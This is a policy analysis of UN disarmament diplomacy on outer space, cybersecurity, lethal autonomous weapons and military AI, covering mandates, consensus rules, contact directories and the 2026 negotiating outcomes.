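In late 2023 the Assembly approved two rival successors, a British-sponsored working group on norms and a Russian-sponsored one on a binding instrument. It later replaced them with a single group, which is to draw on both resolutions and recommend ways to prevent an arms race in space "in all its aspects". UNODA's *Open-ended working group on the prevention of an arms race* lists two five-day sessions a year for the group from 2025 to 2028.

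The merger brought the dispute between norms and law into a single group. The group's first session, in April 2025, was supposed to move states beyond that dispute, but *Open in Name Only* (West, 2025) described the session as stumbling. The July session made "cautious progress", according to a later article co-written by West, after governments accepted procedural compromises and narrowed the debate. They also limited civil society participation. At the third session, in July 2026, the Philippines restated its positions on the use of force, the protection of civilian satellite services and self-restraint in activities that could cause interference, according to PhilSA, the country's space agency. The group has until 2028 to agree on recommendations.

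### Did the mandate decide the outcome?

The difference between mandates for voluntary measures and mandates for the elements of a treaty does not explain the results. Voluntary measures won consensus in 2013 and in the Disarmament Commission in 2023, but failed in the working group that September. The two expert groups on a treaty had the same task and the same number of members, but only one succeeded.

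Relations among the major powers explain only some of these outcomes. Russia was at war in Ukraine throughout 2023, yet the Commission reached agreement in April and the working group failed on 1 September. The experts on a treaty failed to agree in 2019 but agreed in 2024, when relations were worse. American policy may have been part of the reason. In 2019 the United States voted against the Assembly's yearly resolution on space TCBMs, which had usually passed without a vote, but in 2023, under a different president, it joined the Commission's consensus.

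A better explanation is how much each text required a major power to concede. The Commission started from a list that a Russian-chaired group had already approved, and its text also supported treaty negotiations. The 2024 report committed no one to a treaty. The mandate of the 2022–23 working group, by contrast, included the idea of responsible behaviour. Russia and Iran rejected that idea in writing before the last session began, and concessions elsewhere in the draft could not resolve their objection.

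This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five completed efforts, and the decisive talks often took place in private. Still, it suggests a risk for an AI group. If its mandate were to draft norms of "responsible" military AI, the experts could spend their sessions arguing over that word when they might have agreed on a notification form.

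## Cybersecurity: from closed expert groups to a permanent UN forum

The idea of responsible behaviour contributed to the failure of the working group on space, but in July 2025 Russia, China and the United States all accepted a permanent UN forum on cybersecurity with "responsible State behaviour" in its full name. The term does not, by itself, make a mandate fail. Russia had used it in its own cyber resolutions, and by 2025 governments had spent two decades working out what it should cover.

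Cyber operations and military AI both depend on software that outsiders cannot see, so cyber operations are also a closer comparison than tanks or satellites. UN documents refer to cybersecurity as the security of "information and communications technologies", or ICTs.

### Six expert groups, 2004–2021

Russia first brought cybersecurity to the General Assembly in 1998. The Assembly later created six GGEs, and four of them agreed on a report.

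| Group | Members | Result | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | 15 | No consensus | None |
| 2009–10 | 15 | Consensus report | A call for talks on norms and for confidence-building measures |
| 2012–13 | 15 | Consensus report | The finding that international law applies in cyberspace |
| 2014–15 | 20 | Consensus report | Eleven voluntary norms |
| 2016–17 | 25 | No consensus | None |
| 2019–21 | 25 | Consensus report | Guidance on carrying out the norms; an explicit reference to the law of war |

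The 2004–05 group could not agree on its subject. Russia wanted to discuss hostile information that crosses borders as well as attacks on networks, while the United States and its allies feared this would give governments an excuse for censorship. The group that reported in 2010 reached agreement by recommending little, mainly more talks and exchanges of national policies.

According to *The new United Nations mechanism on cybersecurity*, a paper from the Berlin think tank interface, the 2013 group was the first to affirm that international law, including the UN Charter, applies in cyberspace. Until then, a government could argue that cyber operations fell into a legal gap. The experts did not settle how the law applies, for instance how much damage a cyber attack must do before the victim may respond with force.

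The 2015 group wrote the eleven norms. Three of them are limits. States should not:

- knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts
- damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, in breach of international law
- harm another state's computer emergency response team, or use their own team for attacks

The other eight are things that states should do:

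- cooperate to make the use of ICTs more stable and secure
- weigh all the relevant information before blaming anyone for an incident
- help one another against criminal and terrorist uses
- respect human rights online
- protect their own critical infrastructure
- respond when a state whose infrastructure is under attack asks for help
- keep harmful hidden functions out of the supply chain
- encourage people to report software flaws, and share the remedies

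The norm on infrastructure covers only activity by a state that is "contrary to its obligations under international law", in the wording that the UN reprints in the 2025 final report of its cyber working group (A/80/257). A government can therefore claim to respect the norm while attacking an enemy's power grid if it considers the attack lawful, as some wartime attacks may be. The norm is unclear wherever international law is unclear, and the next group tried to clarify that law.

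### Why the 2017 group failed

Western experts in the 2016–17 group wanted the report to confirm that three sets of rules apply to cyber operations: the right of self-defence, the rules on countermeasures (normally unlawful steps a state may take against another that has wronged it) and international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Cuba's expert, Miguel Rodríguez, objected publicly that such a text would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations and help states justify punishing others by force. Michele Markoff, the American expert, answered that governments unwilling to confirm these rules seemed to want freedom to act as they liked in cyberspace. Russia and China reportedly shared Cuba's objections.

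Both sides had a point. Only a few governments can trace a cyber attack reliably, so a right to strike back benefits them more, and a weaker state could face retaliation based on evidence it cannot check. But if the rules on force did not apply, a state could legally use a computer to cause damage that it is forbidden to cause with a bomb. The 2013 experts had avoided this dispute by agreeing on the principle without specifying how it would apply.

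The 2019–21 group found wording that both sides could accept. Its members noted that international humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, and added that recalling its principles "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict". The second point addresses Rodríguez's complaint almost directly. Cuba was not a member of that group, which may also have helped.

### Two groups at once

Until 2018, the General Assembly had created each cyber group through a Russian resolution. After the 2017 breakdown, Russia proposed an open-ended working group, arguing that a handful of states should not set rules for everyone. The United States and its allies disliked the Russian draft's list of norms, which departed from the 2015 text. According to *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*, an overview by Digital Watch, a service that follows these talks, the resolutions behind the working groups also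 cover matters such as propaganda, which had divided the experts in 2005. The United States proposed a sixth expert group instead.

Neither side had enough votes to block the other's proposal, and many governments voted for both. Resolution 73/27 created the working group, and resolution 73/266 created the expert group. Both groups adopted reports by consensus in 2021.

The working group left the rules largely unchanged, but every government that took part endorsed them. It put the agreed points in its report and moved disputed proposals, including those for new legal obligations, into a summary by the chair. Governments whose proposals were not agreed could still point to them in a UN document.

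The Assembly created another working group, to run from 2021 to 2025, before the first one had finished. Burhan Gafoor of Singapore chaired its eleven sessions. Its members adopted annual progress reports by consensus, agreeing to set up a directory of contacts in 2022, on the directory's rules in 2023, and on the outline of a permanent forum in 2024. Reporting each year reduced the risk that a single dispute would leave the group with nothing agreed. A GGE usually produces one report at the end of its mandate, so a disagreement in the last week can leave it with no agreed report at all, as happened in 2017.

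The members also adopted eight voluntary CBMs, none of which limits what a state may do. They appear in a 2024 UN progress report (A/79/214). Besides the directory, they include sharing national cyber strategies, holding workshops, exchanging advice on protecting infrastructure and working with private companies.

The 11 norms are still those that 20 experts wrote in private in 2015. The open groups added none, and in 2025 states were still discussing several proposals for new ones. Large meetings may be bad places to draft. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* describes long-winded statements in the working group's plenary sessions that left little room for technical depth and frustrated many delegations.

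### The directory of contacts

The expert groups' 2013 and 2015 reports recommended national points of contact and a directory of them, according to UNIDIR's *Confidence-Building Measures* (2026). The UN opened the directory on 9 May 2024, eleven years after the first report.

The directory's rules are in an annex to the working group's 2023 UN progress report (A/78/265). Taking part is voluntary. A government can list a diplomatic contact, a technical contact or both, and each can be an office or a named person. Each entry gives a telephone number, an email address and the contact's working languages. UNODA keeps the list on a protected website, and governments get their login details through their missions in New York. The directory only helps officials find one another, and they exchange sensitive information on other channels that they choose themselves.

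Suppose that malicious software shuts down hospitals in country A, and A's technicians trace the traffic to servers in country B. The annex suggests a procedure:

1. A's technical contact calls or emails B's technical contact and gives a name and affiliation.
2. A describes the incident as fully as it can, asks for information and indicates how urgent the matter is.
3. A proposes a channel for further messages and names the agency that will handle this incident.
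4. B answers at once if possible. Otherwise it promises to look into the matter and estimates when it will reply.
5. The two agree on the channel, and B names its own lead agency.

Meanwhile, the diplomatic contacts can talk to each other and take the matter to more senior officials if tension rises. Everything the two sides exchange stays confidential unless both agree to share it.

Two provisions make it easier for B to answer. B can acknowledge the message without accepting A's account of events, and A's notice that someone is using B's territory for a wrongful act does not in itself make B responsible for the act. Without these provisions, B's lawyers might well advise it to say nothing. B can still stay silent, since each state decides whether and how to respond.

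To keep the list current, UNODA sends a "ping" to every contact twice a year and asks for a reply within 48 hours. If a contact doesn't reply, UNODA tries to reach the government in other ways and encourages it to correct the entry, but there is no penalty. The working group also ran a simulation exercise over four days in March 2025, and UN staff have drafted a message template. Governments want the template to stay optional so that nobody has to fill in a form during an emergency.

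By the opening day, 92 states had named contacts, according to Digital Watch's *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security* (2024). The UN's *First Committee, 18th plenary meeting* (2025) records Gafoor's figure of around 120 in October 2025. That is well above the 75 governments that reported to the arms register in 2025, perhaps because naming a contact reveals much less than reporting on weapons. But more than 70 UN members have still not joined, and a government can use the directory only to reach others that have.

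### Agreeing on a permanent forum

As the working group neared its end, governments had rival plans for what should follow. France and a group of partners had proposed a "programme of action" in 2020, mainly to help states carry out existing norms. Russia wanted a permanent body that would also develop new rules and eventually a treaty. In 2023, governments agreed in principle on a "single-track" forum, which would spare small delegations from following two sets of talks again.

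The 2024 outline satisfied both camps by leaving the treaty question open. The forum is to help states carry out the norms, and states may also develop new ones. It is also to study how existing law applies, "noting the possibility of future elaboration of additional binding obligations, if appropriate". This wording lets Russia bring up a treaty at every session without committing the United States to one.

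The working group still only narrowly reached consensus on its final report. Gafoor (2025) wrote to delegations on 10 July that the path to consensus was "extremely narrow" and asked them to request no more changes. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) covers the meeting the next day. The Arab Group regretted the loss of a dedicated place for international law. Canada thought the text did not capture how far views on the law had converged, while Russia rejected the automatic application of international law to cyberspace and called for a convention. The United States dissociated itself from paragraphs on gender and the UN's development goals, which meant rejecting them without blocking the rest of the report. Nobody formally objected, and the group adopted the report. The General Assembly later endorsed it in resolution 80/16.

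### How the Global Mechanism works

The new forum, the Global Mechanism, is open to all UN members, has no end date and takes every decision by consensus. It runs in five-year cycles, each with two periods of two years followed by a year for review. In each of the first four years, governments meet for one week in plenary and one week in thematic groups. The temporary working group met more often, with three sessions in its last year alone.

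States can change the forum's design at the review conference, which on this schedule falls in 2030, but only by consensus. Any one government can therefore block changes that would strengthen or weaken the forum. The protection against weakening probably reassures small states.

The plenary covers five subjects: threats, norms, international law, CBMs and capacity-building (the UN's term for training and technical help). One thematic group deals with specific security challenges and the other with capacity-building. Specialists from a pool nominated by governments brief each group. The delegates then discuss a few issues in detail and can send draft recommendations to the plenary, which takes the decisions. Their meetings are informal, partly because delegates may join online. The thematic groups are an attempt to recover some of the technical depth of the old expert groups within a forum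 that everyone can attend.

Companies, universities and non-governmental organisations can attend the plenary, speak in sessions set aside for them and submit papers. Organisations with UN consultative status need only inform the secretariat of their interest. Any other organisation needs accreditation, and a single government can delay this by objecting to the chair, with or without giving a general reason. The chair then consults for up to three months, but can put the case to a decision only if there is consensus to do so, which in practice must include the objecting government.

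In July 2026, more than 30 organisations and experts protested against an "unprecedented number" of such objections in Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026). Such objections would be a serious weakness in a forum on AI, where private companies hold much of the knowledge. Under the final report, the access rules "shall in no way create a precedent for any other UN process", so governments designing an AI group would have to negotiate stakeholder access again.

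The Global Mechanism already deals with some AI questions. In the final report, states noted that AI models make malicious cyber activity easier to carry out, and stressed the need to secure AI systems and their training data. An AI group would overlap with this work, so its opponents could object, as Russia did over space, that the topic belongs to another UN body.

### The first year

At the organisational session on 30 and 31 March 2026, governments elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair for 2026 and 2027, although Russia complained about the procedure used to clear the nomination beforehand. They failed to agree on an agenda or on who would lead the thematic groups, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. López held informal consultations over the following months. When the first full session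 opened on 20 July, governments adopted the agenda without objection, and López confirmed four co-facilitators for the thematic groups, according to UNIDIR's *GM summaries*.

Delegates spent most of the July session stating their positions. They made 324 statements in nine meetings, about one every five minutes if each meeting ran three hours. The UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a transcript of the last meeting, records an angry exchange in which Russia accused Italy of propaganda and Ukraine defended the public naming of attackers. Russia also pressed for binding agreements and a better contact directory, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by the Russian association NAMIB. UN staff reported that India had offered to pay for an online portal for cooperation and training, which the UN would have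 had difficulty building because of its own budget troubles.

López closed the session by asking delegates for flexibility, saying that consensus would remain the rule but could not become "an endless negotiation over every word" of a first proposal. The thematic groups were due to hold their first meetings from 7 to 11 December 2026, and their results would go to the plenary in 2027. Nearly two and a half years after governments agreed on the outline, the forum had organised itself and heard their views but had not yet agreed on any substantive new measure.

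### Have the norms and contacts changed what states do?

Sceptics can point out that hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine on 23 December 2015, the same day the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the report containing the eleven norms. A Russian expert had helped to write the norm against damaging critical infrastructure. In 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, but Russia denies involvement.

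The wider trend is also discouraging. In their 2025 final report, governments expressed serious concern about increasing malicious activity against critical infrastructure and noted that a number of states were developing cyber capabilities for military purposes. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, argued that technology and great-power rivalry had outpaced efforts to agree on norms, but welcomed the permanent forum as a major outcome.

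Rising attacks do not prove the norms useless. Criminals carry out many of the attacks, there are more connected systems to attack every year, and nobody can count the operations that governments considered and dropped. But no evidence could refute this argument, and it gives little reason to believe that the norms restrain anyone.

A better defence is that the norms give governments a common standard for judging one another. The Ukrainian delegate told the July session that states name attackers publicly to protest jointly against malicious behaviour. An accusation probably carries more weight when the accused government has accepted the norm it is accused of breaking, though the Ukrainian case suggests that a determined state can tolerate the embarrassment.

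Contacts between officials have produced a more concrete success. According to the UN's transcript of the July debate on CBMs, Tonga's delegate said that existing relationships with partners brought rapid help after a 2025 attack on the country's health system, and led to a joint public attribution with Australia and New Zealand. But Tonga's response team had built those relationships over a decade in a Pacific network, and the countries involved were friends. The delegate did not credit the global directory, and said that Tonga was still working to complete its own entry. The case shows that prior contact helps in a crisis, but not that two hostile governments would use a UN directory.

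The directory itself is harder to judge, because its users keep their exchanges confidential. A successful ping proves only that someone reads the inbox. Argentina's delegate argued in July that the tool's success depends on states trusting it enough to use it when they need to. The European Union sees the directory mainly as a complement for states with no existing contacts with one another, according to a statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS. Independent research could help, but interface's *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, which maps how states carry out such measures, points to a lack of earlier work on the question.

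The immediate problem for small states is a shortage of staff. Vanuatu's delegate said that the same few officials often had to run the UN directory, a round-the-clock network under the UN cybercrime convention, links between emergency response teams, and regional arrangements. A separate AI contact directory would give those officials another channel to monitor.

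## Autonomous weapons: an expert group asked to draft rules

A different expert group, in Geneva, has had the task of agreeing on rules for lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which can select and attack targets without further human action. This is harder than joining the UN's cyber contact directory, for which a government has to supply little more than a telephone number.

The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The treaty is a framework to which governments have so far added five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the usual example of a ban that came before anyone used the weapon. A protocol binds only the states that join it. By May 2026, 111 states had joined the laser protocol, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese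 news report.

### Open to every treaty party

The CCW group is also called a group of governmental experts, but every party to the treaty can take part, so its form is closer to that of an open-ended working group. Its observers include states outside the treaty, international organisations and civil society groups (Acheson 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*).

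The treaty parties create the group, set its task and decide whether to extend it, either at a yearly meeting or at a review conference every five years. The 2025 yearly meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, and set the dates for the next sessions.

The group's mandate and its report both require consensus, so a single government can block either one. The General Assembly, by contrast, can create a group by majority vote.

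### From discussion to drafting

In 2013 the parties asked the chair of their meeting to convene experts informally to discuss the questions these weapons raise, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The Fifth Review Conference then set up the formal group, according to the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025). The group's first task was to explore options and agree on recommendations.

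By 2019 the group had agreed on eleven guiding principles. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) cites two of the group's central points: international humanitarian law applies to these weapons, and humans must stay responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles did not settle which weapons, if any, states should ban.

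In November 2023 the parties told the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last four words allowed governments to work on the content of an agreement before deciding whether it would be legally binding. This was the group's first three-year mandate, and the parties hoped it would finish before the end of 2025, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, but the group needed the full three years.

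Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, wrote a draft and kept revising it as governments commented. The governments spent much of 2025 on the draft's description of an autonomous weapon. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal". Most governments wanted to drop it, because an army might otherwise claim that the rules did not cover a weapon that only wounds people or destroys objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to cover only weapons that identify targets as well as select and engage them, to leave out guided missiles. Britain, Switzerland and others replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra word could make the rules too narrow.

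Governments also disagreed about whether humanitarian law requires human control. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that it already does so implicitly. The United States considered human control useful guidance for obeying the law but not a legal requirement. On the US view, an army that uses a weapon without such control breaks the law only if the attack itself is unlawful.

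In September 2025, Brazil read out a statement for 42 parties that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft. France, Germany and Peru were among them. The statement did not specify whether the result should be binding.

### The text of September 2026

In den Bosch opened the last session by reminding delegates of their task: "Nothing less, but also nothing more", according to a United Nations transcript. On the final day, 4 September, American and Russian opposition still made diplomats doubt there would be an agreement, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. The group adopted its report that night.

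The text uses the narrower wording for both disputed words. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target, with possibly deadly results, without an operator intervening. It excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the time. The description would therefore exclude a missile that homes in on a ship chosen by the people who fired it, but include a drone sent to search a valley and attack any tank it finds.

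The 日本時事新聞 report lists the main things that states should do under the text:

- operate the weapons under a responsible human chain of command
- set suitable limits on the scale of an operation, the types of target, the duration and the area
- make it possible, where feasible, to stop or disable the weapon
- guard against bias in data and AI models
- guard against automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's judgement too much

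Responsibility for using the weapon stays with people.

A careful commander would already be familiar with several of these steps. The ICRC complained that the group had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law and had failed to agree on specific bans or limits. The ICRC wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour their users cannot predict. The ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support, but the final text did not include it.

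France was more positive and told other governments that the report contained clear prohibitions. Both assessments can be right if the prohibitions cover only weapons that no one could use lawfully, since humanitarian law already forbids those. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript of the session.

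The late cuts were possible because governments had agreed to each paragraph only provisionally. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), began with the condition that nothing had reached consensus "until everything has reached consensus". A delegation could therefore reopen a sentence it had accepted a year earlier, and do so in the last week, when the others had the most to lose by refusing. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

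### What governments wanted next

The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the text and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Governments gave their first reactions a week later at a preparatory meeting. According to an automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, nearly all of them praised the report and wanted to continue working within the CCW, but they disagreed on whether to negotiate a treaty.

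Peru's ambassador was to chair the conference committee on autonomous weapons and promised to run it impartially. Peru itself had taken a side by joining thirteen other governments in proposing a draft protocol in 2023.

Britain wanted a new mandate that could win broad support and preserve the consensus, and did not call for negotiations. France said the group could be given a mandate to negotiate an instrument, but was ready to accept something else. Germany had signed the same 2025 statement as France. In November all three resisted a binding law and favoured a non-binding agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian. According to the same summary, European and NATO states expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to accept one. France and Germany may have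 been willing to negotiate a protocol while preferring a non-binding agreement, but there is too little evidence to be sure.

In a paper of 4 November, the United States said it wanted a non-binding text, which governments could update as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It argued that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

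Russia went further and saw no convincing case for any additional restriction. It thought each state should decide for itself how humans control its weapons. It also said that discussing the subject in any other forum would be counterproductive, and promised to work constructively on a new mandate.

In September the American delegation also suggested that states voluntarily tell one another how they apply humanitarian law to autonomous weapons, which it called a "confidence building and transparency measure" valuable in its own right. India likewise wanted the group to compare how governments were carrying out the principles at home. Both countries preferred further technical work to a quick treaty, so supporters of a ban might reasonably suspect them of offering an exchange of information instead. But the proposals also show that at least two major military powers can accept such an exchange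 in principle.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of meetings in 2027 to negotiate a protocol, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold's articles give the most detailed public account of the talks, but Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

### The vote in New York

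Three weeks before the conference, governments voted on the same question in the General Assembly's First Committee. The Assembly has adopted an Austrian-led resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, separate from its resolutions on AI in the military domain. The 2024 resolution led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended. States could raise subjects there that get little attention in the CCW, such as the use of these weapons by police or armed groups.

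In December 2025 the Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to call on the CCW parties to complete their text "with a view to future negotiations". The United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution, voted against. Bruun and colleagues attribute the change partly to the new American administration.

The October 2026 draft called on the parties to start negotiating an instrument. The First Committee approved it on 29 October by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained.

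States that voted for an "instrument" did not necessarily support a treaty. During the Review Conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Even this smaller group would have easily won a vote among 128 parties. But the conference did not decide by vote, so Russia and the United States, which had been outnumbered in New York, could each block a mandate in Geneva.

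### The dispute over observers

The trouble began on 12 and 13 November, before the conference opened, when Russia refused to approve the agendas of two smaller CCW meetings unless the other parties restricted when observers could speak. One meeting was on explosive remnants of war and the other on mines and booby traps. Both ended without an agenda.

Russia's real target was the European Union. The EU has attended as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, Russia set three conditions:

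- observers would speak only in one block at the end of the day
- they would speak "in a non-politicised manner"
- if any party complained of a breach, the whole block would stop

Ireland, which then held the presidency of the EU's Council, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany and other EU members objected that one delegation would take over the conference president's powers. Britain thought giving observers a slot at the end of the day implied that they had nothing to add. The United States, whose position on the treaty was closer to Russia's than to Ireland's, also objected to the conditions.

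When the Review Conference opened on 16 November, Russia blocked its agenda too, as Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and could not formally review how the convention was working. The mandate talks took place behind closed doors. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair over the exclusion of non-party states.

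### The last night in Geneva

Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. On Friday afternoon the meeting room screen showed a plan for a "framework protocol", a term few people there seemed to understand.

Supporters of a treaty then gave up one point after another to win over Russia and the United States. The "framework protocol" became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, and then just an instrument with both kinds of provision. At about two in the morning, the text was an offer to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This no longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions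 and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The conference ended shortly before five on Saturday 21 November.

The 日本時事新聞 report compares the result with three earlier proposals.

| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meetings |
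|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report to the 2031 Review Conference | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six others | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument whose nature is left open | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

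Under the new mandate, the group is to produce a text that explains how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states can implement that law. It will also consider whether the law needs further development. In its 2028 report, the group must recommend the text's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. The ten days of meetings will cost an estimated $348,700, and the treaty's small support office will get one more full-time employee.

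The United States got its ten days a year and avoided any commitment to a treaty, but it had to accept a deadline at least a year earlier than it wanted. The new mandate does more than extend the old one, because the parties also endorsed the September text and moved the group from formulating elements to writing the instrument.

Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, described the glass as "half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that some exhausted negotiators said the deal was better than nothing and proved that UN disarmament talks could still function.

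### Delay and participation

Critics of consensus can point to how long the process has taken. The experts first met in 2014 and will report again in 2028, and a protocol adopted then would still need ratification. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who took part in earlier treaty talks, told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty within 15 months.

Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) reports that autonomous weapons have already been deployed in Ukraine, although activists told ABC News that drones able to strike independently had so far appeared only in select instances. Brazil's delegate told the conference that governments were already late.

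A faster treaty might not have kept the weapons off the battlefield. Russia, Israel and the United States voted against even a resolution that recommended negotiations, so they probably would not have joined a protocol and would not have been bound by it. A treaty might still have influenced them by making the weapons disreputable or by reducing the number of buyers, but that effect would have been slower and less certain than that of a legal ban. The clearer harm was the loss of the ban on unpredictable weapons. Most governments wanted it, but a few could remove it without persuading anyone.

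Defenders of consensus argue that rules matter most when the states with the most advanced weapons accept them. South Korea and Japan made this point in September, and India valued the CCW for bringing major military powers together with a wider membership. There is some evidence for this argument. Russia and the United States voted no in New York in October, but they joined the consensus in Geneva in September and November. The American delegation said an agreed description of these weapons had "long eluded" the group. Such a description would be useful even without a treaty, because governments cannot notify one another about autonomous weapons until they agree which weapons count as autonomous.

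But taking part in the talks has not yet restrained the leading military powers. They accepted a text that gave them no new legal duties, and Russia used its place in the CCW to halt three meetings in nine days. Consensus has mostly produced delay in negotiations on binding rules. The case for it is stronger in a voluntary exchange of information, because an exchange without these powers would omit the systems that most worry everyone else.

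Governments that want a treaty sooner have other routes. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of the parties (at least 65) can call a negotiating conference that all states may attend. By August 2026, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft, though some might not vote to bypass Russia and the United States. Governments could also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either of those treaties.

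## Military AI in the General Assembly since 2024

Besides autonomous weapons, armed forces use AI to sort intelligence, recommend targets and plan supplies. Since 2024, the General Assembly has adopted a separate series of resolutions on "AI in the military domain". The Assembly can decide by majority, so Russia and the United States cannot stop this work by objecting, as they can under the CCW.

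The latest step is a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. The First Committee approved a text providing for it on 30 October 2026, with 171 of the 193 UN member states in favour, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), an article on the South Korean government's website. The text takes effect only if the full Assembly adopts it.

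The dialogue appears from its name to be neither an expert group nor an open-ended working group. "Structured dialogue" is not a standard UN format, so the name alone does not establish how long the talks last, how they reach decisions or whether they produce a report.

| Year | Votes in favour | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 159 (full Assembly) | A report by the Secretary-General on governments' views |
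| 2025 | 167 (full Assembly) | Three days of informal exchanges |
| 2026 | 171 (First Committee) | A "structured dialogue" |

### The first resolution and the Secretary-General's report

The Netherlands and South Korea have led all three texts. The Assembly adopted the first on 24 December 2024 as resolution 79/239, with only North Korea and Russia against. The resolution, which Digital Watch reproduces as *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), affirms that international law covers military AI throughout its life cycle, from early design to retirement. The cyber expert groups did not agree on the equivalent point until 2013. But the resolution's cautious wording, that the law "applies to matters governed by it", leaves governments free to disagree about what those matters are.

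The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to collect views on the opportunities and dangers of military AI, with a focus on uses other than autonomous weapons. This focus kept the new work from overlapping with the talks in Geneva. Bruun and colleagues note that the resulting report, A/80/78, was the first by a Secretary-General on the subject.

The United Nations report, including its annex of replies, is more than 100 pages long. Governments sent views, as did the ICRC, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the academic research project AutoNorms, and the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a panel of specialists.

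Collecting replies like these is a modest form of transparency, because a government that answers puts its concerns and policies on the public record. But the Assembly asked for opinions about military AI in general, so a government could answer fully without describing any system it owns or how it tests one. The Assembly also held a single round, while the UN's 1988 guidelines call for repeated practice.

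### The American reversal

When the Dutch delegation presented the second text to the First Committee in November 2025, it said the sponsors had consulted other governments bilaterally, in small groups and in open meetings, according to a United Nations transcript. The Assembly adopted the text on 1 December as resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against.

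The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, its delegation now warned that the new text "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" of global governance. Three days of informal talks fall far short of global governance, but the Americans were right that they would lead to further steps. The Assembly had moved from a report to a meeting, and less than a year later the First Committee approved a further dialogue.

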